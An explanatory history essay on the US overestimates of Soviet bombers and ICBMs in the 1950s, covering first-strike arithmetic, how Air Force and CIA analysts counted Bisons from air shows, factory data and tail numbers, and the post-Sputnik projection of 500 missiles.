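# The bomber gap and the missile gap: how wrong counts of Soviet forces entered first-strike calculations

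## What a first-strike calculation needs to know

In the bomber gap and the missile gap, two Cold War episodes, the United States expected the Soviet Union to build far more long-range nuclear weapons than it did. The bomber gap occurred in the mid-1950s. The missile gap, where the error was larger, lasted from 1957 to 1961. In February 1960 the US intelligence agencies agreed on a forecast, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach either country from the other, on launcher by mid-1961. "On launcher" means on a pad and ready to fire, which excludes missiles in factories or storage. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA volume of histories and documents, reprints a table comparing the forecast with analysts' later finding that the Soviet Union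 had four launchers in mid-1961.

The forecast was 35 to 50 times too high, and it added to the fear that Soviet missiles could destroy American bombers on the ground. Most of the American power to answer a nuclear attack was based at a few dozen airfields of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the US Air Force command that held the nuclear bombers and, later, the ICBMs. Officials tried to calculate whether the bombers there would survive a Soviet missile attack, using the count of Soviet missiles as one input.

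### First strike and retaliation

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. The weapons that survive and can still hit back make up the retaliatory, or second-strike, force. A government considering a first strike has to estimate how much damage that force could do. A large lead in missiles does not help it much if the surviving weapons can wreck its cities. If almost nothing would survive, the attack may look worth the risk, and the side with the vulnerable force has its own reason to strike early in a crisis.

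Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, made this distinction central to the American debate. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) complained that the United States had tried to match Soviet progress with more bombers and rockets, when deterrence depends on being able to strike back after an attack. One old atomic bomb on the right airfield can destroy a great many modern aircraft. He took an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had argued that even with 10,000 missiles, the Soviet Union would be foolish to attack if the United States had ten obsolete bombers carrying ten hydrogen bombs. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter put the chance that any one of the bombers would survive at about one in a million, even if they were dispersed to ten places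 and protected by extremely strong shelters.

Surviving an attack is also only one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. The force must first operate in peacetime at an affordable cost and without accidents. After an attack, someone must decide to retaliate and get the order through. The bombers must then reach enemy territory, get past its air defences and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

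The attacker's ICBM total matters a good deal in a first-strike calculation, as one input among several, but comparing it with the other side's total is very little help in judging who could survive an attack. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*, published while Robert McNamara was Secretary of Defense, went a little too far in concluding that counting ICBMs to measure a gap was "a meaningless drill in arithmetic".

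### The inputs

A first-strike calculation estimates how much of a retaliatory force a given attacking force would destroy, and what would survive. An annex to the February 1960 CIA estimate sets out most of what goes into one:

- The number of attacking missiles on launcher. The attack has to go off in a single salvo, because bombers can leave their airfields within minutes of an alarm. A missile that waits in storage for a free pad comes too late.
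- Reliability. Some missiles are under repair at any given time, some fail on the pad and some fail in flight. The estimate gave a separate percentage for each.
- Accuracy. Engineers express it as circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aiming point inside which half the warheads fall. For the first Soviet ICBMs the American figures ran from 3 to 5 nautical miles.
- Warhead yield, or explosive power, which determines how wide a miss still destroys the target.
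- The number and hardness of the targets. Soft targets, such as parked aircraft, have no protection against blast, while engineers build hardened ones to survive all but a near hit. The attacker must also know exactly where each target is, which rules out submarines at sea.
- Warning time. An ICBM needs about thirty minutes for the trip, and radar could give the defender some part of that.
- The share of bombers in the air, which no ICBM can hit.

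Reliability, accuracy, yield and hardness combine into one number, the probability p that a single missile destroys its target. If a warhead destroys anything within a distance R of its impact, and impacts scatter evenly in all directions in a bell curve, the chance of landing within R is 1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²). This chance is 50 percent when the CEP equals R, and halving the CEP raises it to 94 percent. Multiplying the chance by the missile's reliability gives p. A missile that works eight times in ten, and lands close enough six times in ten when it does, has a p of 0.48, or roughly one half.

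### The assurance formula

An attacker who wants better odds than p aims several missiles at the same target. Each one fails with probability 1 − p. If the missiles succeed or fail independently of one another, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

American estimators used "assurance" to mean the probability that a target receives the intended damage, given the number and quality of missiles aimed at it.

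Take a defender with 50 airfields and an attacker whose missiles each have a p of one half.

| Missiles on launcher | How the attacker aims them | Assurance at each airfield attacked | Airfields left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | one at each of 4 airfields | 50% | 48 |
| 50 | one at each airfield | 50% | 25 |
| 100 | two at each airfield | 75% | 12 or 13 |
| 200 | four at each airfield | 94% | 3 |

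An attacker with 200 missiles would come close to disarming the defender, while an attacker with only four would start a war and leave most of the defender's forces intact. An error as large as the one in the 1960 count therefore completely changes the result of the calculation, even if every other input is right.

The returns also diminish. In the example, the first 50 missiles destroy 25 airfields, and the last 100 destroy only nine more. For one of its cases, the CIA estimate gave the rule of thumb that lowering the required assurance from 90 to 70 percent would halve the number of missiles needed, and lowering it to 50 percent would cut the number to a third. The formula gives nearly the same ratios, 0.52 and 0.30. Solving it for n gives n = log(1 − assurance) / log(1 − p), so p cancels out when one compares two levels of assurance for the same missile. The formula also gives Wohlstetter's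 one in a million if a thousand missiles are aimed at each of Rovere's ten bombers and p is only about 1.4 percent.

With a 94 percent chance of destroying each airfield, an attacker has only about a 4 percent chance of destroying all 50. The lower figure matters if the attacker cannot tolerate even a few surviving bombers. Assuming that missiles fail independently also favors the attacker. If every missile has the same guidance flaw, or the attacker has misjudged the strength of a shelter, the fourth missile is likely to fail for the same reason as the first three. The estimate also assumed that every working missile would launch within minutes of its scheduled time, and its drafters admitted that they could not quantify how unlikely that was.

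### Bombers that have already left

An attacker needs to know how many bombers will be on the ground when its missiles land, because destroying an airfield doesn't destroy the bombers that have already left it. If each of the 50 airfields has ten bombers and the attacker aims four missiles at each field, about 31 of the 500 bombers survive a complete surprise. If a warning lets a third of the bombers take off before the missiles land, about 188 survive the same attack.

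A third was a realistic figure for bombers on alert. CIA's *Some Animadversions Regarding the Matter of the 'Missile Gap'* (1959), an internal memorandum by an analyst tired of alarming talk about the gap, described SAC as able to keep between a quarter and a third of its bombers fuelled, armed and ready to take off within fifteen minutes. The first would take off five minutes after the alarm, and the others would follow at intervals of a minute or two. If some Soviet missiles landed several minutes before others, part of the force would therefore escape.

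According to Wohlstetter, many Americans wrongly believed that a third of SAC's bombers were in the air and ready for combat at all times, not just ready to take off. Testimony to Congress in 1956 put their average flying time at 31 hours a month, or about 4 percent, and that included flights without bombs or with half-empty tanks.

With so many inputs open to dispute, two competent people could use the same missile count and disagree about the danger. The CIA memorandum quotes General Curtis LeMay, a former head of SAC, on war games: "Tell me your assumptions and I'll tell you your results." For the sake of argument, the memorandum accepted 200 to 500 Soviet ICBMs and even complete surprise. It still estimated that American bombers, submarines and surviving missiles would deliver at least 100 megatons on the Soviet Union, and judged that no responsible Soviet planner would risk this. Wohlstetter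 thought the United States might be unable to deter an attack at critical moments in the 1960s.

### Who counted, and what they could see

The American count came from National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the agreed judgments of all US intelligence agencies. CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970), a file of internal papers on the affair, describes how they were written. The agencies sent in contributions, and committees of technical specialists prepared the material on missiles. The Board of National Estimates, chaired by the historian Sherman Kent under the director of the CIA, wrote the draft from these. The CIA also consulted outsiders, including some forty advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959. The heads of the intelligence agencies then met as the United States Intelligence Board to approve the text, and any member who disagreed could register a dissent in a footnote.

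The February 1960 estimate had contributions from the CIA, the State Department, the Army, Navy and Air Force intelligence staffs, the Joint Staff, the National Security Agency and the Atomic Energy Commission. Bird and Bird point out that the military services knew forecasts of Soviet weapons would affect their shares of the defence budget. The Air Force, which owned the bombers and the ICBMs, tended to estimate high, and the Army and Navy low. Government directives had for years reserved military intelligence for the services and confined the CIA largely to economic and scientific subjects. Self-interest probably explains why some agencies estimated higher than others better than it explains the error itself, since in 1960 even the lowest estimates were above the true number.

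The larger problem was that nobody in the West could see the missiles. The Soviet government closed most of its territory to Westerners and watched those it let in. For most of the 1950s, Western services had no spies with access to the missile programmes, and émigrés could mainly describe the past. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of the period, notes that outsiders saw Soviet forces mainly on occasions the government controlled, such as the May Day parade.

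Test flights were the exception, because radar and radio receivers outside the Soviet Union could follow them. In a draft briefing note of February 1961, Kent wrote that the agencies had fairly good evidence about the missile's range, propulsion and warhead weight, but that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". The estimators therefore knew a fair amount about p but very little about n. Kent would have preferred to give no numbers, but he thought the ICBM was too important to say nothing.

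Intelligence analysts filled gaps in the evidence by reasoning about Soviet motives. A National Intelligence Estimate of March 1956, reprinted in the CIA history, says that the evidence was too thin to support its forecast alone, so the forecast also rested on judgments of what Soviet leaders might think they needed. The 1960 estimate used the same method to estimate the Soviet force goal, the number of missiles the Soviet government was aiming for. It ran the first-strike calculation backwards, from the damage a Soviet planner might want to do to American bases to the number of missiles that would take.

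### The true count and the believed count

The true count is the number of missiles the Soviet Union had on launchers, which was four in mid-1961. The believed count is the US estimate of that number, which was 140 to 200. The damage in an actual attack would have depended on the true count, but American policy depended on the believed count, which could change how many missiles Congress paid for or how many bombers SAC kept on alert.

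A Soviet planner did not need to estimate his own country's missiles. Wohlstetter warned American readers, "It is important not to confuse our uncertainty with his." American doubts about the number and accuracy of Soviet missiles would not deter a planner who knew both.

Each side also held beliefs about what the other believed. A Soviet leader with four missiles who thinks Washington credits him with 150 can try to use them as a threat. If he thinks Washington knows the truth, he has more reason to fear an American first strike. The 1960 CIA estimate, which forecast 140 to 200 Soviet missiles, also depended on such beliefs. It based the forecast partly on how many missiles a Soviet planner would want, which required a guess about what American forces he expected to face in a few years. The estimate assumed that he could predict those forces fairly accurately from open sources.

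## The bomber gap, 1954–1957

The first large American error about Soviet long-range forces concerned bombers, before ICBMs existed. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had only medium bombers: the Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29, and from 1954 the twin-engine Tu-16 jet, which Western governments called the Badger. According to the CIA history of the period, either could just reach North America on a one-way mission. American analysts assumed that Soviet designers would develop an intercontinental jet bomber in stages, as American designers had, and in 1954 the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 100 of them by mid-1959.

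### Planes over Moscow

In April 1954, American air attachés in Moscow watched from a distance as Soviet crews rehearsed for the May Day air show with a new four-engine jet bomber, which the West named the Bison. Its performance was apparently close to that of the American B-52. The attachés reported at least twelve Bisons and perhaps twenty. Air Force intelligence reasoned that if the Soviets could fly that many at once, they had probably built 25 to 40. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes the episode in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), a history of nuclear strategy from which Bird and Bird reprint a chapter.

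Serious alarm began on Aviation Day, 13 July 1955. In Kaplan's account, the attachés counted ten Bisons, then a formation of nine, then nine more. Air Force intelligence again assumed that about half of the planes built were in the air, so it estimated from the 28 counted that nearly 60 existed. Doubling the count had some basis, since every air force has planes that cannot fly on a given day. The show also included the first three examples of a second heavy bomber, the propeller-driven Bear. Analysts concluded that Soviet industry had skipped a stage and begun a crash programme.

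Accounts differ on how many planes flew in the display. The CIA history describes it as a deception in which apparently the same ten Bisons circled back and passed the stand again in new formations, so that observers thought they saw at least 20 and inferred that there were up to 40. Michael Krepon writes in *The Bomber Gap* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) that ten Bisons and Bears made six passes, for an apparent total of 60. Kaplan mentions the theory that planes circled back only in a footnote, as unconfirmed speculation by analysts years later.

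The CIA history adds that the ten aircraft were probably all the Bisons in existence. That is hard to reconcile with the twelve or more that the attachés reported fifteen months earlier, unless they miscounted then or the planes had circled at the rehearsal too. Later production figures fit the lower number better. The agencies eventually estimated that Soviet factories had finished about 40 Bisons by July 1956, and Army intelligence put output at two or three a month. Subtracting a year's output at that rate leaves between five and 17 in July 1955. The calculation is rough because the rate may have varied during the year, but the result is well below both 28 and 60.

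Even if the fly-past was a trick, it explains only part of the error. Counting ten planes as 28 nearly tripled the apparent size of the fleet. American analysts then doubled the count, so they would have estimated twice the true number even if the Soviet Union had openly displayed every bomber it had.

### From floor space to 500 bombers

Kaplan stresses that the air shows did not produce the forecasts on their own. They seemed to confirm a much larger body of calculation about the Fili plant, the factory that built all the Bisons. It stood in Moscow, where attachés could not go inside but could hear and often see finished bombers taking off. The planes flew to a nearby air base and never came back, so nobody had to tell departures from arrivals. Air Force analysts estimated the plant's future output in several steps:

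1. They measured the factory on German reconnaissance photographs from the Second World War, which the Americans had captured, and added any new buildings that the attachés had noticed. They then worked out how many bombers a plant of that size could produce if it used its floor space as efficiently as possible.
2. They applied a learning curve, a rule that American aircraft companies used to predict how output grows as a factory gains experience. If every doubling of the total built cuts the labour per aircraft by a fifth, for example, the hundredth aircraft takes less than a quarter of the labour of the first, and the same workforce turns out planes more than four times as fast.
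3. They assumed that the plant worked two shifts.
4. They assumed that within a couple of years, once Fili had reached the top of its learning curve, the Soviet Union would have built a second Bison plant.
5. They took the plant to be making Bisons in batches of ten, which agreed with their figures for floor space, shifts and learning.

The calculation projected about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s. Its steps are multiplied together, so a mistake in one carries through to the total. Assuming one shift instead of two and no second plant cuts output to roughly a quarter, even with the same learning curve. The steps also all push the estimate upward, because they describe what Soviet industry could produce at maximum effort, and the analysts had very little evidence of such an effort.

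American targeting studies had found that the Soviet Union would need about 500 intercontinental bombers to hit the bases, cities and factories that intelligence officers thought it wanted to hit. The factory estimate matched this supposed requirement, which looked like confirmation. Kaplan argues that the estimate in fact depended on it, because analysts accepted evidence that fitted the requirement, whatever other evidence might suggest. For example, a batch size of ten was logical given the plant's floor space, but it was also the size the plant needed to reach for the Soviet Union to have 500 bombers in time.

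### The forecasts and the force

The agencies wrote these numbers into their formal estimates. CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), issued in March, estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears in operational units at the start of 1956, and forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957), issued in January, raised the Bison forecast to 500 and kept the Bear forecast at 300. Kaplan reports that the Air Force at one point predicted 600 to 800 Bisons.

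According to the CIA history, the Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons, apparently because its leaders were never satisfied with the aircraft. About half of them had stopped serving as bombers by the end of the 1960s, and many became tankers. The Bear remained in service throughout the Cold War, but in a force of only about 100. The January 1957 forecast was therefore at least four times too high for the two types together, and more than five times too high for the Bison.

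In the foreword to the March 1956 estimate, the drafters warned that they could not say with confidence that the Soviet Union would have these forces. They listed several things that might prove the forecast wrong, including a Soviet decision to concentrate on missiles. By January 1957 the agreed text no longer included this warning. The intelligence chiefs of the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Joint Staff wanted to restore a paragraph with almost the same wording, but it appears only as their footnote. The estimate of bombers in service was still 40 Bisons and 35 Bears in October 1956, nine months after the first count, while the forecast had gone up by 100.

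The January estimate also used its bomber forecast to calculate the size of a possible Soviet attack. It projected about 1,500 Soviet long-range aircraft in mid-1960, including medium bombers. Of these, 1,150 could set off for the United States from forward bases in the Arctic and elsewhere, and about 910 would reach their target areas, not counting losses to American defences. More than half of the 1,150 were heavy bombers on two-way missions, some of them refuelled in the air. The other 535 were Badgers, which would not have had enough fuel to return.

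If the Soviet Union flew only its heavy bombers, from their home bases, 720 could take off and 570 would reach their targets. By the same ratios, about 140 would get through from a force of 200, roughly the real number of heavy bombers at its peak. Hydrogen bombs from 140 aircraft would still have been a catastrophe for American cities. The difference between 570 and 140 matters much more for a first strike against a long list of airfields.

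Even if the Soviet Union had had the 800 bombers in the inflated forecast, it could hardly have used them all in a surprise attack. According to the estimate, a maximum attack would need so much preparation that it would almost certainly be detected in advance, so Soviet planners would have to choose between the heaviest attack and the least expected one.

### The airpower hearings

In 1956 Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri held three months of hearings on American air power. Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions, had been the first Secretary of the Air Force. Their conclusion, according to Krepon, was that the Soviet Union already had more B-52-class bombers than the United States and would achieve strategic superiority in the air between 1958 and 1960 unless the Air Force got more money. General LeMay, then head of SAC, testified that the Soviet Union would be stronger from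 1958 on, and "if he is stronger, he may feel that he should attack."

LeMay inferred a motive for war from a comparison of totals, without asking how many American bombers would survive. The argument was still persuasive. Henry Kissinger, then an academic writing on nuclear strategy, reported in 1957 that the Air Force witnesses generally agreed the country would be in "dire peril" by 1959.

President Eisenhower thought the threat was inflated and wanted to hold down the deficit, and he was heavily criticized for it. The Air Force pressed for faster production of the B-52, and American factories eventually built almost 750, nearly four times the size of the Soviet fleet of Bisons and Bears at its peak.

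The air shows were only partly responsible for this, because advocates of air power had been asking for more bombers well before anyone in the West had seen a Bison. Krepon points to the Finletter Report of January 1948, in which a presidential commission called for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable. The Soviet displays gave these advocates a number to quote and a date by which the country had to act.

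### What the U-2 photographed

The United States got its first good look at Soviet airfields while the bomber gap was still in dispute. The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that the CIA operated secretly, made eight flights over Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union between 20 June and 10 July 1956. A CIA mission list puts one of them over Moscow on 5 July, and CANDE Museum's *Metz, France* records that the plane photographed both the Fili plant and the airfield at Ramenskoye where the Soviets tested the Bison.

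Photo interpreters worked on the film until the end of August. They found no Bisons at any of the nine long-range bomber bases that the planes had photographed. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100. According to *The End of the Bomber Gap*, an extract from the CIA's account of the U-2, the photographs proved the Air Force wrong and allowed the White House to refuse its requests for more B-52s. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, later called the pictures "million-dollar" photography.

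The pictures were very good evidence against a large fleet already spread across the Soviet bomber bases. They did not show that the Bison force was tiny, because the flights had covered roughly a third of the home bases, which the March estimate had numbered at about 25. Observers had seen 22 Bisons in the air together on 26 April, so at least that many existed that summer, yet none appeared in the photographs. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* is about right in concluding that the absence of Bisons did not rule out Soviet production of them, but did mean that there were fewer than analysts had estimated.

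Photographs from July 1956 could show even less about 1960. The agencies could accept every picture and still expect a second plant, which is more or less what they did. The January 1957 estimate, which contained the highest forecast, came out four months after the interpreters had finished studying the photographs.

Secrecy also limited how the photographs could be used. When the CIA began to give Congress lower figures for Bison production in November 1956, it could not explain where they came from. Some members suspected that the Air Force had exaggerated the earlier figures to get money, and others thought that the White House had ordered the lower ones to save money. Inside the CIA, only people in particular jobs had access to the photographs, which were kept in a locked room, and the security office kept the information out of the agency's own publications. Many of the analysts who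 worked on Soviet forces therefore never saw the best evidence about them.

### Counting by tail number

The strongest challenge to the forecast itself came from economists. Ed Proctor ran the CIA division that estimated the cost of Soviet forces, and he used this responsibility to obtain all the data on bomber production. His staff knew from studying other Soviet industries that serial numbers can reveal a lot about when and where a factory made something. The attachés had used long lenses to photograph the serial numbers on the tails of some aircraft outside the Fili plant.

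According to Kaplan, the analysts found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They suspected that the plant was building Bisons in batches of five and starting each new batch at the next multiple of ten.

The other explanation was that the missing planes existed but nobody had photographed them. The analysts checked this against a second set of markings, which showed when each aircraft was made. About as much time had passed between number 22 and number 24 as between number 24 and number 31. If the plant had built numbers 25 to 30, the second interval should have been much longer. Each batch had half as many aircraft as assumed, so Soviet output was about half of what the official estimate required.

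The Air Force objected to this evidence because it was negative, resting on the failure to find something one would expect to find if it existed. Its officers pointed out that their own estimate fitted the floor space, the 1955 air show and everyone's understanding of Soviet intentions. The CIA had only the absence of planes with certain numbers from a sample that the Air Force considered too small.

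A small sample can be enough to determine batch size. If the plant had been building batches of ten, and every aircraft was equally likely to be photographed, about half the numbers seen should have ended in 5 to 9. The chance that ten different aircraft would all have numbers ending in 0 to 4 is about one in a thousand. The assumption of equal chances is open to doubt, since the attachés photographed whatever they could see, but the production dates supported the same conclusion without relying on it. The CIA clearly had the better argument on the narrow question of batch size.

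The Air Force's other points were weaker than they looked because most depended on one another. Its floor-space figure assumed efficient use, an assumption based on its view of Soviet intentions. Proctor's analysts concluded that the plant was not working at full capacity or in two shifts, that it had not reached the top of its learning curve, and that no second plant was on the way. They had more trouble explaining the air show, and could only suggest that it was a fluke or that the Soviets had flown every bomber they owned.

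The services' positions in the dispute matched their interests in the defence budget fairly closely, and Army intelligence sided with the CIA. Whatever its motives, the Army's case was sound. In a footnote to the January 1957 CIA estimate, the Army's intelligence chief observed that the Soviet Union would have to add more than ten Bisons a month to have 500 by mid-1960, while the evidence pointed to two or three. He proposed a range of 180 to 500, with the lower figure about what three a month would give.

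### How the estimates came down

In *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*, a CIA memorandum of 16 May 1957, the Board of National Estimates estimated that Soviet operational units had 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. The previous summer's estimate had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by the middle of 1957. The Board noted that the Soviet programme had "again lagged behind our estimates" and agreed that this cast doubt on the projection of 800 heavy bombers for 1960.

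It nevertheless advised against changing the figure. There were inconclusive signs that Bison production was finally picking up, and several more months of evidence would allow a better estimate. The Board also did not want to revise the bomber forecast separately from those for missiles and submarines, and it knew that the subject was contentious. These were reasonable concerns for an office that had to get eight agencies to agree on a text, but they left in force a figure that the office itself no longer trusted.

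Twelve days later the agencies approved CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), a study of whether the Soviet Union might be fooling them. They judged it unlikely that a hoax had inflated their count of existing bombers, because Soviet officials had passed up easy ways to raise it and had let through evidence that lowered it. But they admitted that the forecast for 1960 rested more on deduction than on evidence, and that the Soviet Union could be keeping a slow bomber programme going just to make Americans expect a large one.

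The drafters thought this improbable too, but for general reasons. They reasoned that the Soviet Union needed a powerful intercontinental force and would have to rely mainly on bombers for some years, so it would build them. The forecast rested on the same argument, so the argument could not serve as a check on it. The drafters seem to have recognised this problem. They wrote that their judgment was valid only as far as their general understanding of Soviet leaders was, and that they could not rule out that they had deceived themselves.

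The formal estimates did not come close to the true count until 1958. John Eisenhower compared the last two estimates in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written for his father's staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster. The table shows them with the two earlier estimates. The figures in the last two rows include tankers, although the Air Force insisted that those for 1957 covered bombers alone.

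| Estimate | Heavy bombers credited at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | about 75 | 700 by mid-1959 |
| January 1957 | about 75 | 800 by mid-1960 |
| Late 1957 | 90–150 | 400–600 by 1960 |
| 1958 | 100–125 | 100–200 by 1960 |

The agencies split three ways over the late 1957 figures. The Army and the Joint Staff thought them too high, and the Navy accepted only the bottom of the range. The estimate that followed the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 still allowed for 600 heavy bombers. Kaplan writes that the launch ended the quarrel in the CIA's favour and that the big bomber projections then disappeared from the estimates, but they disappeared a little more slowly than his account suggests.

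Kaplan is more convincing on why the agencies eventually gave way. In the 1958 estimate, they attributed the missing bombers to a Soviet decision, probably made within the previous year or so, not to build up the existing types rapidly. This explanation let them keep assuming that the Soviet Union had wanted 500 intercontinental weapons aimed at the United States. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence applied the same number to missiles.

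## Sputnik and the projection of 500 Soviet missiles, 1957–1959

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the Soviet Union had fired a rocket of intercontinental range. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field*, issued that March, had called positive intelligence on the subject "minimal". At the time, American estimators expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. After the launches of 1957 they brought the date forward by about two years, to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to CIA's briefing paper *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*.

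### What the launches proved

The rocket flew from Tyura Tam in Kazakhstan, the launch site of a new test range that ended about 3,500 nautical miles away on the Kamchatka Peninsula. A U-2 photographed the site two days after the announcement. In September Allen Dulles told the National Security Council that the Soviet Union had probably carried out a flight test. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting records his warning that the agencies had no evidence of the missile's range, accuracy or specific character.

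By early November the agencies knew of four large rockets launched from Tyura Tam. The first two flew on 21 August and 7 September, the third carried Sputnik on 4 October, and the fourth carried a second, much heavier satellite on 3 November. In December the agencies reviewed the launches in CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE), which is an estimate on a single pressing question. They used the satellite weights announced by the Soviet government to estimate how far a missile based on the rocket could fly. A two-stage rocket able to orbit the 1,120-pound second satellite could probably carry a 2,000-pound warhead 5,000 to 6,000 nautical miles. If the rocket had used a third stage, an ICBM with the same engines might reach only 3,800 to 4,500 nautical miles.

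The Sputnik launches proved that Soviet engineers had very powerful engines and could make the stages of a large rocket work together, but they proved much less about the weapon. A satellite launch can succeed even if the orbit is slightly wrong, while the same guidance error would make a warhead miss by far more than the five nautical miles the drafters expected of a Soviet ICBM. The intelligence chief of the Joint Staff thought the August and September flights had tested the satellite launchers, and that the ICBM test programme had not yet begun.

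The launches did not show whether the Soviet Union was producing or deploying the missile. The drafters admitted that they did not know which factories were working on it, and that they had no direct evidence of preparations for quantity production or of operational launching sites. They still thought the Soviet Union had had ample time to finish some sites and might be building many more.

### Ten, 100 and 500 missiles

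The December estimate described a force that nobody had seen. It defined a "first operational capability" as ten prototype missiles with trained crews at finished sites, then examined whether the Soviet economy could support a programme of 500 missiles. Over 10 to 14 months, output would rise from six or seven missiles a month to 40 a month. Factories might have to build more than 700 missiles to deliver 500, because testing, training and spares would absorb the rest. Launch and guidance crews would need about 28,000 men, and the whole system would cost the equivalent of $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion, depending mostly on how well the sites could withstand blast.

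The drafters concluded that the Soviet Union could afford this. They also wrote that they had chosen the figures "arbitrarily" and had no evidence that the Soviet government was planning such a programme.

Eight months later they made another estimate in NIE 11-5-58, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. The table compares these two estimates with the general surveys of Soviet power from November 1957 and December 1958. The entries for the surveys come from John Eisenhower's White House summary, which doesn't give a date by which the Soviets would have 100 missiles.

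| Estimate | 10 missiles (probably would have) | 100 missiles (could have) | 500 missiles (could have) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-4-57, 12 November 1957 | 1959 | – | – |
| SNIE 11-10-57, 10 December 1957 | mid-1958 to mid-1959 | mid-1959 to mid-1960 | mid-1960 to mid-1962 |
| NIE 11-5-58, 19 August 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961, or 1962 at the latest |
| NIE 11-4-58, 23 December 1958 | 1959 | – | 1962, possibly 1961 |

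Kaplan, citing a 1963 memorandum, dates the projection of 500 Soviet missiles to the November 1957 survey. John Eisenhower's two-page summary mentions only ten prototypes for that survey and gives 500 for the December 1958 survey, with almost the same target years that Kaplan reports. The summary may have omitted the earlier figure, but the two surveys may well have been confused in the memorandum. The figure certainly appears in the SNIE of December 1957.

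The agencies thought the Soviet Union probably would have ten missiles and could have 100 or 500. The SNIE blurred this important distinction. It said that the Soviet Union would seek a "substantial ICBM capability as rapidly as possible", and a footnote to that sentence defined "substantial" as 500 missiles. A reader could therefore take the SNIE to predict that the Soviet Union would build 500 missiles as fast as it could. In August 1958 the drafters changed the word to "sizeable" and added footnotes explaining that 100 and 500 were arbitrary measures of capacity, not probable stockpiles.

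The caveat soon disappeared. On 29 August 1958, Symington wrote in *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower* that Dulles had estimated in a briefing that the Soviets "will have 500 operational ICBM's" within two or three years of their first ten. Dulles may have left out the caveat himself.

The December projection assumed fixed sites where each launching position had one missile ready and another in storage, so the first salvo would have been 250 of the 500 missiles. Even 250 would have left SAC with only one or two airfields standing in the earlier example of 50.

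### Where the 500 came from

According to Kaplan, when the 500 intercontinental bombers failed to appear, Air Force intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure. By 1958 the Air Force could also measure the floor space of missile factories from U-2 photographs. It applied the method it had used for the Fili plant and arrived at about the same number.

Kaplan's notes cite no document for the substitution, and the match is loose because the January 1957 estimate had projected 800 heavy bombers, of which only 500 were Bisons. People also tend to choose round numbers like 10, 100 and 500 when they have no better basis for an estimate. It is quite possible that someone carried the figure over, since 500 had also been the supposed targeting requirement, but the estimates do not show whether this happened.

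There is better evidence that the agencies carried over the assumption behind the number from bombers to missiles. Howard Stoertz, who joined the staff of the Board of National Estimates in 1956, said in an interview for WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the agencies were convinced the Soviet Union was determined to put the United States under threat of attack. When the Soviet Union launched rockets but did not build the expected bombers, he said, they concluded that it had shifted its priority to missiles.

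Stoertz also wrote the CIA's own account of the missile gap in November 1968, which survives in the agency's file of internal papers under the subject CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). He called the SNIE of December 1957 the greatest overestimate of the period and blamed inadequate evidence and a lack of American missile experience to judge it against. He also listed influences on the estimators, including Sputnik, Khrushchev's statements, the cutback in Soviet bombers, Soviet success with shorter-range missiles and worry about the American retaliatory force.

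Stoertz was partly defending the agency. He had worked on the estimates and was writing for the director's possible use with a new administration. Thin evidence explains how the estimators could be so wrong, but it doesn't explain why they guessed too high. The influences Stoertz listed all pushed the estimates upward, as did the assumption that Kaplan emphasises. The two accounts agree on this point more than their tone suggests.

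According to Stoertz, the specialists had expected a Soviet satellite at about the time Sputnik was launched. They were impressed, however, that several successful flights had come so close together and that the ICBM booster had launched the satellite, because the United States had tended to keep its satellite and missile work apart.

Some people who had no military branch's interests to protect were also alarmed. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard scientist who later became Eisenhower's science adviser, thought parts of the August 1958 estimate were too low. Briber reported in *Memorandum From Briber to Killian* that Kistiakowsky expected the Soviets to have closer to 100 missiles than ten by the end of 1959 and accepted the figure of 500 for 1961–62. Kistiakowsky also thought the estimate understated the missile's accuracy and reliability.

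### Khrushchev's claims of mass production

On 5 February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He had been making similar threats all winter. *The Growing Missile Gap*, an American press article, reported his boast that he had only to press a button to destroy Turkey in a day, and his claim to Senator Hubert Humphrey that he had a missile with a range of 14,000 kilometres. The article said that American intelligence agencies had learned from long experience to take such statements seriously.

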